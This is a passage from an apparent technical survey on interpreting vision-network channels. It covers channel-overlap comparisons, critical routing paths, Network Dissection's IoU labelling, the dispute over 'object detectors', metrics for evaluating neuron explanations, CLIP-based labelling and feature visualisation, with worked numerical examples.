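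This objection requires the two photographs to have similar gradients, which is guaranteed only in a layer where the logit is a weighted sum of the layer's outputs. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) points out that in earlier layers, gradients can change drastically between nearby inputs. Channels may also still do better than other directions, because ReLU sets many of their values to exactly zero, which could make the lists of important channels more distinctive. To attribute the overlap to the channels, a researcher would have to repeat the count on randomly rotated directions of the same layer and find less overlap.

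The highest-ranked channels may also be a poor guide to what makes two images similar. *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (2019) examined 1,000 same-class pairs of images from a face-recognition dataset. On average, the ten components that contributed most to a pair's similarity score accounted for less than 30% of it.

### Images scored for the same class

When a researcher explains several bedroom photographs by their "bedroom" logits, the gradients that multiply the activations are the same, or nearly the same, for all of them. Suppose the last layer has three channels with weights of 3, 0.5 and 0.2 for "bedroom":

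| Photograph | Mean activations | Contributions to "bedroom" |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 1, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 0.2 |
| Airport | 1, 1, 3 | 3, 0.5, 0.6 |

The first channel contributes most to the scores of both photographs because its weight is so large, even though it is not the most active channel on either. An airport scored for "bedroom" therefore has the same top channel as a real bedroom. To correct for this effect, a researcher can score unrelated images for the same logit and use the overlap in their top channels as the baseline.

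Many studies of "critical paths" select channels by their effect on an output that the images share. In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) ranked the filters of VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, separately for each of ten classes. They multiplied a filter's mean activation on images of the class by the size of its gradient for that class's logit, and kept only the top 10% of filters in the last six convolutional layers. The reduced networks accepted 98.6% of the images of their own class and 11.0% of the others. With ten equally common classes, these rates mean that about half of the images a reduced network accepts belong to other classes, although Yu and colleagues describe the paths of different classes as almost exclusive. Each class's ranking also uses the gradient of a different logit, so some of the difference between rankings comes from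 the choice of logit rather than from the images.

### Critical routing paths

In the best-known study of this kind, *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2018) found a separate path through VGG-16 for each image. They multiplied each channel's map by a number called a gate, which started at 1. For each image, they adjusted the gates over 30 optimisation steps to keep the output probabilities close to the original ones while making the sum of the gates as small as possible. The solution also had to preserve the network's top prediction. The channels whose gates stayed above zero formed the image's critical path.

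A path contained 13.5% of the channels on average over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Using only these channels reduced top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses, from 90.0% to 88.5%. In the full network, switching off the most important 1% of each path's channels cut top-1 accuracy by 34%. So the paths include channels the network depends on.

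Wang and colleagues then grouped images by their gates and found that the groups matched the ImageNet classes better in later layers than in earlier ones. They describe this as the emergence of semantic concepts. But the optimisation forces each path to reproduce the network's prediction, and images of the same class mostly have the same prediction. Later layers also connect more directly to the output. The groups would therefore match the classes better with depth even if the gates reflected only the network's prediction.

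Comparing images within one class largely removes this problem, and the results suggest that paths reflect what images look like. Grouped by path, photographs of tench, a kind of fish, formed one group of fish seen from the side and another of squatting anglers holding their catch. One photograph turned on its side had a very different path. For 100 classes, the researchers also asked online workers which of two groupings looked more consistent. The workers preferred the grouping by paths in 52% of cases and by ordinary activations in 22%.

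The most revealing test used adversarial images, which are photographs altered with noise too faint for people to notice but which the network misclassifies. Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a tabby cat so that the network labelled it "car wheel". Its path resembled that of the original photograph in early layers but came to resemble the paths of car wheels in later ones. The altered photograph still looked like a cat to a person and still showed one, so the network's answer can explain the overlap with car wheels, but the image's appearance and meaning cannot. The later channels may still encode wheels and have been activated by the noise, but the overlap would be the same if the noise merely activated channels that raise the "car wheel" logit.

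Khakzar and colleagues found a more basic flaw in choosing paths this way. A small group of neurons that reproduces the prediction may include neurons that were inactive on the image. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B, with weights of 1 and −2, and both inputs have an activation of 1. The sum is −1, so ReLU sets the neuron to zero. If the optimisation removes B, the sum becomes 1 and the neuron becomes active. The path can then include this neuron, although it was inactive in the original response.

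To show how bad this could get, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning algorithm that deliberately looked for neurons that had been silent on the image. When it kept 10% of VGG-16's neurons, about 69% of those had been silent. With Wang and colleagues' method, the figure was about 8% if the gates started at 1, and the paths strayed much further if the gates started at random values. Wang and colleagues had started the gates at 1 without discussing the choice, and Khakzar and colleagues think this starting value explains why the resulting paths seemed meaningful.

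Selecting neurons by attribution avoids choosing inactive ones, because a neuron with zero activation has zero attribution relative to a zero baseline. For a photograph of a bird, Khakzar and colleagues generated synthetic images to see what each method's top neuron in the last convolutional layer responded to. The neuron with the highest attribution responded to features of a bird's eye, and the top neuron from Wang and colleagues' pruning method, with gates starting at 1, responded to feathers. The other pruning methods selected neurons unrelated to the photograph. This is a good reason to prefer attribution when comparing lists of neurons, but lists made by attribution can still overlap because of base rates, similar activations or a shared output.

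### Shape, colour and texture

Even after all these corrections, a channel that two images share may be responding to how they look. Studies of digits suggest that this is common. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) traced back from the predicted digit to find the smallest set of connections that supplied a fixed share of each important neuron's input. It merged the paths of all correctly classified training images of each digit, then compared these merged paths between digits. In LeNet, a small digit classifier, the average Jaccard similarity between digits was about 0.5. The most similar pair was 5 and 8, at 0.6, while the digit 1 averaged about 0.35 with the others.

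Qiu and colleagues attribute both results to shape, which is surely a better explanation than meaning, since 5 is closer to 6 than to 8 as a number. Shape also better explains the pairs in *DRNet*, since 6 and 9 have little in common except that each looks like the other upside down. Both studies show that overlap can track visual similarity that meaning doesn't explain. The low figure for 1 may partly reflect the size of its path. A digit with a single stroke could activate fewer neurons, and if its path had only 350 connections, all of them among another digit's 1,000, the Jaccard similarity would still be only 0.35.

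When different classes share important channels, that can count against the idea that those channels have specific meanings. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) averages the attributions for each of ten digits and compares all 45 pairs. It interprets high similarity as a sign that the classes share the same circuits and low similarity as a sign that each class has its own. On this interpretation, a channel that matters equally for 5 and 8 is a poor candidate for a detector of either digit.

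Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues found overlaps that may be due to texture using *ChannelExplorer*, an interactive tool for seeing how well a network's layers separate classes. Its Jaccard view summarises each channel's activations by a single number, lists the most active channels for each image and displays the overlap for every pair of images. In a network trained to tell real high-resolution photographs from artificially sharpened ones, coral reefs overlapped strongly with cliffs, and orangutans with Persian cats. The researchers suggest that the network was responding to stony and furry textures, which a sharpening network might reproduce imperfectly. The task did not require the network to learn what the photographs showed. If the same overlaps had appeared in a network trained to classify objects, a reader might well have attributed the one between orangutans and Persian cats to a concept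 such as "mammal".

In a classifier, the two explanations are harder to tell apart. The same tool showed high overlap between bison and oxen, and between ibexes and bighorn sheep, in InceptionV3. The animals in each pair are related and also look alike. Single channels pose the same difficulty. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a channel in VGG-16 that responds to turquoise water, both above and below the surface. A beach and a coral reef could share this channel because both contain water or because both contain turquoise, and finding more beaches and reefs that share it would not show which reason is correct.

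### Separating look from meaning

The solution is to choose images so that appearance and meaning vary independently, as in Pohl and colleagues' example of ripeness and redness. This requires four kinds of pairs. The last column gives an invented result for a layer in which random pairs share seven of their top 20 channels:

| Pair | Example | If only look matters | If only meaning matters | Shared channels |
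|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar look, same meaning | Two white beds | More than random | More than random | 12 |
| Similar look, different meaning | White bed, table with a white cloth | More than random | Same as random | 10 |
| Different look, same meaning | White bed, dark bunk bed | Same as random | More than random | 8 |
| Different look, different meaning | White bed, red tractor | Same as random | Same as random | 7 |

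The usual evidence for the inference is the first row, which fits both explanations. The two middle rows help distinguish them. Among pairs with the same degree of visual similarity, those that share a meaning have an average of 1.5 more channels in common (12 − 10 and 8 − 7). The effect of visual similarity, calculated the same way, is 3.5 channels (12 − 8 and 10 − 7). Someone who had compared only the white beds with random pairs would have attributed all five extra channels to meaning.

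The researcher has to score every photograph for the same logit, including the tables, the tractors and the random pairs. Otherwise only the two beds would share an output, which would look like an effect of meaning. It also helps to use a network whose classes are not the objects in question. A scene classifier, for example, has no "bed" output, so one can compare beds from several kinds of room.

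Visual similarity must be measured independently of the network under study, for example by human ratings or comparisons of colour and outline. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) studies neurons that respond mainly to bodies but also to certain objects, and pairs each such object with the body image that most resembles it. The second row needs pairs of this kind, but the paper measures resemblance by the similarity of a convolutional network's activations, weighted by their importance for the neuron. That works for finding the visual feature that drives the neuron, but it would be circular in a test of overlap, because similar activations produce similar rankings by themselves.

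Each row also needs many pairs. *End-To-End Data-Dependent Routing in Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2021) nearly follows this design, using three photographs: a hummingbird against green, a hummingbird against blue and an electric ray in water. It traces how a network with two parallel paths divides its processing between them for each photograph. This comparison can illustrate how colour and class affect processing in different layers, but one photograph of each kind is too few to measure either effect.

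A positive effect of meaning would still describe whole lists of channels rather than any single channel. To make a claim about one channel, a researcher has to check that it ranks high for white beds and dark bunk beds but not for tables with white cloths. With 512 channels, about 26 would pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance, so the channel has to be tested on different images from those used to pick it. The result could also come from an unmeasured visual similarity, such as pillows on both kinds of bed.

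Finding no overlap would be just as hard to interpret. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* found groups of channels in VGG-16 that have similar activations but contribute differently to its predictions. If several channels respond to beds, two photographs containing beds may have different bed channels at the top of their lists, and the overlap won't reflect what they have in common.

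### Using overlap to find candidates

Overlap works well for reducing thousands of channels to a few worth testing, and Hohman and colleagues used it this way. For each image, they measured each channel's highest activation and recorded the most active channels in every layer until these accounted for 3% of the layer's total. They then counted how many images of a class had each channel on their lists, and linked the channels in adjacent layers that influenced each other most.

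For the tench class, the early layers contained many channels that seemed to respond to fingers, hands and people, while channels for fish and scales first appeared in a middle layer. Hohman and colleagues looked at the training photographs and found that most of them showed a person holding the fish. They then examined lionfish, which people rarely hold because of their venomous spines, and found no channels for people. The comparison supports the explanation that the network had learned to associate tench with anglers. Someone who inferred shared meaning from shared channels would have taken the hand channels to be part of the network's representation of a tench. The comparison does not show whether the channels respond to hands or to skin-coloured shapes, which would require photographs that contain one without the other.

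Overlap can also show which layers to examine. Black and brown bears shared many channels in a middle layer, but separate channels for black and brown fur appeared closer to the output. Horse-drawn carts most resembled harvesters and snowploughs in early layers, bison and oxen in middle layers, and machines again in the final layers. A claim that two classes share important channels may therefore hold only for some layers.

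Removing the shared units tests whether the network uses them. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found 22 neurons in an audio network that were selective for both angry and happy speech, and set their outputs to zero. This affected those classes more clearly than removing randomly chosen neurons did, so the network was using the 22 neurons. But anger and happiness are very different emotions, and people often express both by speaking loudly, so removing the neurons cannot show whether they respond to emotion or to volume.

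## Matching channel responses to labelled concepts

One way to test what a channel responds to is to take photographs in which someone has already marked every bed, wheel and airplane, and check whether the channel's strongest activations fall on any of them. This is more direct than comparing the important channels of two photographs, which can only suggest what a channel responds to. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, using a collection of images called Broden, which has labels for 1,197 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) replaced these labels with the output of a second network, which marks where it detects each of 1,825 concepts.

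### How Network Dissection labels a channel

The 2020 version of the method has five steps for each channel:

1. Run the network on a large set of photographs and record the channel's activation map for each one.
2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 1% of positions across all the photographs.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its photograph, filling in the values between the original ones by interpolation, and mark the region above the threshold.
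4. For every concept, count the positions that lie in both the marked region and the concept's mask, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them. This ratio is the IoU (intersection over union).
5. Label the channel with the concept that has the highest IoU, and count this as a match only if the IoU is above 4%.

In a hypothetical set of ten photographs with 1,000 positions each, a channel exceeds its threshold at 100 of the 10,000 positions. Airplanes appear in two of the photographs and cover 150 positions, 50 of which are among the channel's 100. The intersection over union (IoU) for airplanes is therefore 50 / (100 + 150 − 50), or 25%. Another 40 of the channel's positions fall on sky, which covers 3,000 positions, so the IoU for sky is 40 / (100 + 3,000 − 40), or about 1.3%. The channel gets the label "airplane" because that concept has the higher IoU. Each IoU is calculated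 from totals across all ten photographs, so activations in photographs without airplanes lower the airplane score.

The 2017 version used a stricter threshold, which each channel exceeded at 0.5% of positions, and the same 4% cut-off. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off altered the number of detectors in every network, but the ranking of the networks stayed stable. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for determining how many detectors each one has.

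### The last convolutional layer of a scene classifier

In 2020, Bau and colleagues applied the method to a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The last convolutional layer has 512 channels, each with a map of 14 × 14 values. These channels matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The totals count each concept once, even if several channels matched it, as happened with airplanes and heads. Two layers earlier, the channels matched fewer object classes (28) but slightly more parts (25). With more than 900,000 pairs of channel and concept to compare, some matches could be due to chance, and checking for this requires a separate control.

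A channel that responds to something missing from the vocabulary of labelled concepts may get no label, or the name of something that merely overlaps with it. To see how often the labels made sense to people, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, showed online workers the image patches that most activated each unit of an AlexNet scene classifier. The workers judged whether a word or phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a description that people had already accepted as valid. For these units, workers accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of the phrases that people had written. The gap was smaller for objects (75% against 90%) than for textures (39% against 96%). In the first layer, workers accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. Some of the disagreements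 were between a texture and the thing that has it, as when Network Dissection labelled a unit "chequered" and people had written "windows".

### The airplane unit

The best-known match in the VGG-16 network is unit 150, which Bau and colleagues call an airplane detector. Five of the 365 scene categories concern aviation: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. None of them is a label for airplanes, and photographs in these categories don't always contain an airplane. Even so, the unit's IoU with airplanes was 9.0%.

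The researchers then tested the unit on ImageNet, whose photographs and categories were not part of the network's training. Two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, "airliner" and "warplane", are airplanes. Classifying a photograph as an airplane whenever the unit's highest activation exceeds 23.4 gives a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplanes above the threshold and the share of other photographs below it, so guessing would score 50%.

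This is a good result for a channel that nobody trained to find airplanes. ImageNet photographs each focus on a single object, so a channel that detected only airport scenery would probably have done worse. But as with the hypothetical bed channel, a channel can have a high hit rate and correctly reject most other photographs, yet produce mostly false alarms when the object is rare. If both rates were 85.6% and airplanes made up 0.2% of the photographs, only about 1% of the photographs above the threshold would show an airplane. The two rates could also differ, since a hit rate of 71.2% with no false alarms gives the same balanced accuracy.

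### How a 9% overlap can count as a match

An IoU of 9% sounds like a failure, but the scale is misleading. The method fixes the marked region at 1% of all positions, so the highest possible IoU depends on how much of the photographs the concept covers:

| Concept's share of all positions | Highest possible IoU | IoU expected by chance | Share of the marked region that must lie on the concept for an IoU of 4% |
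|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 1% | 100% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 20% | 5% | 1.0% | 81% |

The 4% IoU cut-off is stricter for large concepts than for small ones. If a concept covers 20% of positions, as sky might, a channel that responds to nothing else could still have an IoU of only 5%. No channel can reach the cut-off for a concept that covers more than a quarter of all positions. For a small object, a channel can pass even if more than 90% of the region it marks lies outside the object.

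If airplanes cover 1% of positions, an IoU of 9% means that about 17% of unit 150's marked region lies on airplanes, 17 times what chance would produce. If they cover 0.2%, about 10% of the region lies on airplanes, 50 times what chance would produce. In both cases, the unit is strongly associated with airplanes, but most of its marked region lies outside them.

Some of the shortfall comes from the measurement. Each value in a 14 × 14 map stands for a block of 16 × 16 pixels, so the marked region can't follow the outline of a wing. The masks are also rough, since the second network, which did learn from labelled objects, has a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects. Errors in the masks would usually lower a channel's score, though they could raise it if both networks mistook the same things for airplanes.

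A higher overlap doesn't guarantee a more accurate label. In 2017, Bau and colleagues found a GoogLeNet unit with an IoU of 14.4% for airplanes, using Broden's labels and the stricter threshold. The images that most activated it showed white ellipsoids as well as jets. Another unit had an IoU of 15.2% for dogs but also responded to horses.

### Why the most activating images flatter a label

Zhou and colleagues used a weaker test in the 2014 study that introduced the term "object detector". They showed online workers the 60 images that most activated a unit, and asked them to name a common theme and mark any images that didn't fit it. They counted a unit as having a meaning if more than 75% of the images fitted the theme, and around 60% of the units in each layer passed.

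The 60 images that a unit responds to most strongly are a tiny and unusual sample. Gale and colleagues applied a similar criterion to 721,536 images, of which 60 are about one in 12,000. A label that fits those 60 may be too broad, because the sample doesn't show how the unit responds to other images of the same thing. If all 60 show black cats, "cat" and "animal" fit them as well as "black cat" does. The label may also be too narrow, because the unit might respond a little less strongly to thousands of images of something else, none of which make the top 60. The workers also used the same 60 images to choose the label and to confirm it.

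### Testing the tests

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examined which ways of scoring a label can detect such mistakes. They put the evaluation methods of 19 studies into a single framework. Each method uses two lists of numbers, one giving the unit's activation for every input and the other giving the extent to which the label applies. The inputs may be whole images, pixels or words, and the second list may come from people, a labelled dataset or another network. A formula called a metric then turns the two lists into a score.

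Their first example is a unit that responds only to pets. The data are six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active for the first three:

| Label | Share of active images that the label fits ("recall") | Share of images fitting the label that activate the unit ("precision") | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
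| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the correct label is "pet", recall gives the same score to "animal", which is too broad, and precision gives the same score to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU scores "pet" above all three.

Papers differ in what they mean by "recall" and "precision". Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activation as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. Most work on object detectors treats the object as the truth and the activation as the prediction, which swaps the two terms. The 75% that Zhou and colleagues required is therefore "precision" in their paper but "recall" in Oikarinen and colleagues' framework, where "precision" is what earlier sections called the hit rate.

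Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests. In the missing-labels test, they start from a label that fits a unit well and remove it from a random half of the inputs it applies to, which makes it too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add it to other inputs at random until it applies to twice as many, which makes it too broad. A reliable metric should give the altered label a lower score in both tests.

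For example, suppose a unit is active for exactly the 100 images in 10,000 that show a bed. After the deletion, IoU falls from 1 to 50 / 100 = 0.5, while precision stays at 1. After the addition, IoU falls to 100 / 200 = 0.5, while recall stays at 1. Accuracy, the share of images on which the label and the activation agree, falls only from 100% to 99% after the addition, because nearly all the images contain no bed and leave the unit inactive. For a concept that appears in one image in 10,000, it would fall only to 99.99%. Oikarinen and colleagues found that most failures occur because the concept is rare, as many metrics that work well for common concepts stop working for rare ones.

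They ran the tests on ideal units like this one and on real units from vision and language networks. To pass, a metric had to fall noticeably for more than 90% of the units in every test. Five of the 18 metrics passed:

- IoU
- the F1-score, which is 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) and so always ranks labels in the same order as IoU
- the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between activation and label
- cosine similarity, which equals the correlation if each list has a mean of zero
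- AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds

Recall failed the extra-labels test for every unit, so the common practice of judging a label only by the most activating images can't detect labels that are too broad. Adding some random images isn't enough to fix this. Correlation passed the test on ordinary samples but failed when highly activating inputs made up half the sample.

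In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested the metrics on units whose correct labels they knew, such as those in a classifier's output layer. They measured how consistently each metric scored correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. They suggest that IoU does worse than correlation because it uses only whether each activation is above or below a threshold.

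These results support Network Dissection's choice of metric, but Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as necessary but not sufficient. For a unit that responds to pets, a metric that passes can rank "pet" above "dog" and "animal". However, any metric would give "bed" and "white linen" the same score if white linen covered exactly the same positions as beds in every photograph. A metric also doesn't determine how high a score must be to justify a label.

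### Automatic labels

Labelling images by hand is slow, and a fixed list of concepts leaves out most of what a channel might respond to. Newer methods use CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same space and so can measure how well a word fits an image. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, uses CLIP's scores instead of human labels to choose the word that best fits the images that most activate a unit. It can choose from a long list, such as the 20,000 most common English words.

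Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, check such labels with new images. They give a label such as "submarine" to an image generator and compare the unit's activations for the generated pictures with its activations for ordinary photographs. One of their scores, the AUC, is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than an ordinary photograph does, so a useless label scores about 0.5. They tested the method on output units, whose classes they knew. The correct labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average in four networks, and random labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

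They then compared labelling methods on 50 random units from the second-to-last layer of each of several networks. These were the average AUCs for the convolutional ones:

| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

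INVERT chooses the label with the highest AUC on labelled images, so this comparison may favour it. MILAN writes free-form descriptions, and some, such as "white areas" and "nothing", are very hard for an image generator to draw. In ResNet-18, scores were generally lower in earlier layers, where channels tend to respond to simpler patterns that are hard to put into words.

The high scores show that pictures of the labelled thing usually activate the unit more than ordinary photographs do, but not that the label is broad enough. Generated images of dogs would all activate the pets unit, so "dog" would score about as well as "pet". Both of CoSy's metrics, the AUC and a difference between mean activations, fail the missing-labels test in the form that CoSy uses. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that the method still needs such metrics because the ordinary photographs may include unlabelled dogs,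 and a stricter metric would penalise the unit for responding to them. They recommend adding a test of whether the label fits the images that activate the unit, since that test has the opposite weakness.

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) move from labelling single units to searching whole networks. For each unit, they collect about 30 of the images that activate it most, crop them to the part relevant to the unit, and average CLIP's representations of the crops. A user can then type "watermark" and find the units whose averages are closest to CLIP's representation of that word. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the researchers found units for watermarks and bioluminescence, and more than a hundred units related to dogs. Some units relevant to the class "ox" matched none of the words the researchers had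 listed. The images for these units showed palm trees and watermarks, both of which often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen.

SemanticLens makes it easy to find units worth investigating, but its labels come entirely from the most activating images and so share their bias. Averaging over these images also hides any mixture of concepts, so Dreyer and colleagues separately measure whether a unit's images fall into two unrelated groups. CLIP can also group things by meaning when the network under study distinguishes them by appearance. The researchers give the example of zebras and striped boarfish, whose stripes are similar in meaning but might have very different functions in a network that has to tell the two animals apart.

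### The dispute over "object detectors"

In 2020, Gale and colleagues argued that the hidden units of these networks don't deserve to be called object detectors. Some of their evidence concerns units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They ran the networks on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed a school bus, a trolleybus or a minibus, and recorded how each unit responded. Four of the 49 units they tested show the range of results:

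| Network and training images | IoU with "bus" | Buses with activation above zero | Other images with activation above zero | Buses among the 100 most activating images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Places365 | 15% | 99% | 49% | 53 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 17% | 100% | 91% | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 11% | 99% | 82% | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 8% | 100% | 83% | 58 |

The VGG-16 unit's mean activation was more than ten times as high for buses as for other images (158 against 15). But even the best of the 49 units had only 58 buses among its 100 most activating images. A high IoU didn't reliably predict a high number of buses in a unit's top 100. Of the units in GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the one with the highest IoU (11%) had no buses in its top 100, while the one with the most buses had an IoU of 8%.

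These figures are poor for a detector but far above chance, since fewer than one in a random sample of 100 photographs would show a bus on average. Some of the apparent errors may also be correct, because each ImageNet photograph has only one label, and a street scene labelled as something else can still contain a bus.

Gale and colleagues also found that different measures can suggest different meanings for the same unit. One unit in a fully connected layer of AlexNet scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws on the selectivity index, which compares mean activations. But the most common class among its most activating images was orangutans, at 14%. In the last convolutional layer, the unit with the highest index (0.75) was no clearer a detector, since only 5 of its 100 most activating images came from its best class.

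The butterfly unit shows how much of the dispute is about the choice of measure. This unit, also in a fully connected layer, gave zero activation for 72 of the 1,241 monarch photographs. At its best threshold, its hit rate (the share of monarch images above the threshold) exceeded its false alarm rate (the share of other images above it) by 0.82. Since a hit rate can't exceed 1, the false alarm rate was at most 18%. Gale and colleagues use "false alarm rate" for a different measure, the share of images above the threshold that were not monarchs, which they report as more than 99%. Only about one image in 580 was a monarch, so even a modest share of the other images far outnumbered the hits.

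The airplane unit's balanced accuracy of 85.6% means that its hit rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 0.71 (2 × 0.856 − 1), compared with 0.82 for the butterfly unit. So the unit that Bau and colleagues call a detector separates its object from other things somewhat less well than the one that Gale and colleagues refuse to call a detector. The comparison isn't quite fair to the airplane unit, because AlexNet was trained to recognise monarchs, while the scene classifier had no airplane category. Even so, the two groups largely agree about how such units behave, and disagree about whether a detector has to be reliable when its object is rare. Gale and colleagues are right that the word suggests it does, so unit 150 is better described as "selective for airplanes" than as an "airplane detector".

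### What a matching label supports

An IoU far above chance is strong evidence for the weakest claim about encoding, that the channel responds more to the concept than to other things. To count as a detector, the channel also needs a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate over a representative sample of images, and most published rates are not good enough when the object is rare.

Network Dissection compares locations, so it also gives partial evidence that a channel responds to the object itself. A channel that responded to bedroom wallpaper would be active in photographs of beds, but its marked region would be on the wall. The method can therefore rule out many features that appear elsewhere in the same photographs, but not features that occupy the same positions as the object, such as the linen on a bed or the white, rounded body of an airplane. This is probably why one airplane unit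 also responded to white ellipsoids.

Nearby context is harder to exclude because each value in a deep map depends on a large patch of the image. Zhou and colleagues estimated the size of this patch by covering small parts of images and measuring how much each unit's activation changed. In the last pooling layer of their scene classifier, the patch averaged about 72 pixels wide. An activation centred on an airplane could therefore depend partly on the runway beneath it.

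A channel's label is weak evidence that the network uses its signal, though there is indirect evidence that it does. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of units responding to each kind of object had a correlation of 0.54 with how common the object was and 0.84 with how useful it was for telling scenes apart. This is what one would expect if training produces object units because they help with the task, but a direct test of whether the network uses the labelled units requires removing them. A label can't show that a single channel is better to study than some mixture of channels, so Bau and colleagues also ran Network Dissection on randomly rotated versions of a layer.

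## Synthetic images and tests with human observers

Feature visualisation generates an image that activates a channel as strongly as possible, and people look at the image to see what the channel responds to. The method needs no labels or photographs, so it isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary as Network Dissection is.

### Drawing an image for a channel

Unlike training, feature visualisation keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image. It starts from random noise, calculates how the channel's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation. It repeats the last two steps many times.

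The edge filter described earlier has −1 in both left cells and +1 in both right cells. For a starting patch with values of 1 and 2 on the left and 2 and 2 on the right, its output is 4 − 3 = 1. Brightening the right pixels and darkening the left ones raises the output. If each step changes every pixel by 0.5, with values limited to between 0 and 3, the patch reaches 0 on the left and 3 on the right after four steps, and the output is 6. The finished patch shows the edge that the filter measures. For a channel in a deeper layer, the gradient depends on the whole image, so the computer must recalculate it at every step.

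This simple version doesn't work well on deeper channels. It produces fine-grained noise that activates the channel strongly but has no recognisable pattern, much like the noise in adversarial images (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017, *Feature Visualization*). Researchers therefore add constraints. Some penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also discourages genuine edges. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the channel after these changes build up. The strongest constraints use a second network, trained on photographs, to keep the image realistic. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly relied on small random transformations. They also adjusted the image's spatial frequencies instead of its individual pixels, which reduced the noise further.

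### Causes and correlates

The main argument for the method is that it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. For example, the photographs that most activate a linen channel would nearly all show beds, but an image optimized from noise should show linen without a bed, because adding a bed frame would not increase the activation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) say in *Zoom In* that this establishes a causal link, since everything in the image was added to make the channel respond more.

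That is a little too strong, because the constraints also shape the image. A network trained on photographs might draw a bed under the linen only because photographs usually show one there. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that stronger constraints make images more realistic but can introduce misleading correlations.

A single image can also suggest the wrong feature. For one channel in GoogLeNet, the optimised image had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images together and rewarded them for differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel responded mostly to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture to dog fur. In other channels, the same technique revealed several unrelated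 preferred images. However, the reward for difference can add irrelevant details.

Even a clear synthetic image of a bed would show only that one bed-like pattern is enough to activate the channel. It wouldn't show how many real beds activate it, or how many other things do.

### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Researchers can answer some of these objections by combining feature visualisation with other tests. In the most thorough example, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines the responses of ten channels in a fairly early layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Each channel responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels and prefers a particular orientation.

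Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even with a reward for making the images different from one another. But many of the photographs that most activated channel 379 showed clocks, so the researchers checked whether it was a clock detector by tracing its activation back to the previous layer. They found that the curves in the images were responsible. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations. Images that strongly activated the channel reliably contained curves in the right orientation. Those that activated it weakly tended to have curves that were too flat or slightly rotated.

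These results are better evidence of what the channel's strong activations represent than of how it responds to curves. The channel was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images labelled as curves produced a weak activation or none. The paper gives no precision-recall curve, on the grounds that labelling errors would dominate it, and instead weights each case by the size of the activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the channel's total activation. The researchers think the rest comes from labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible, but they haven't shown a high hit rate on photographs.

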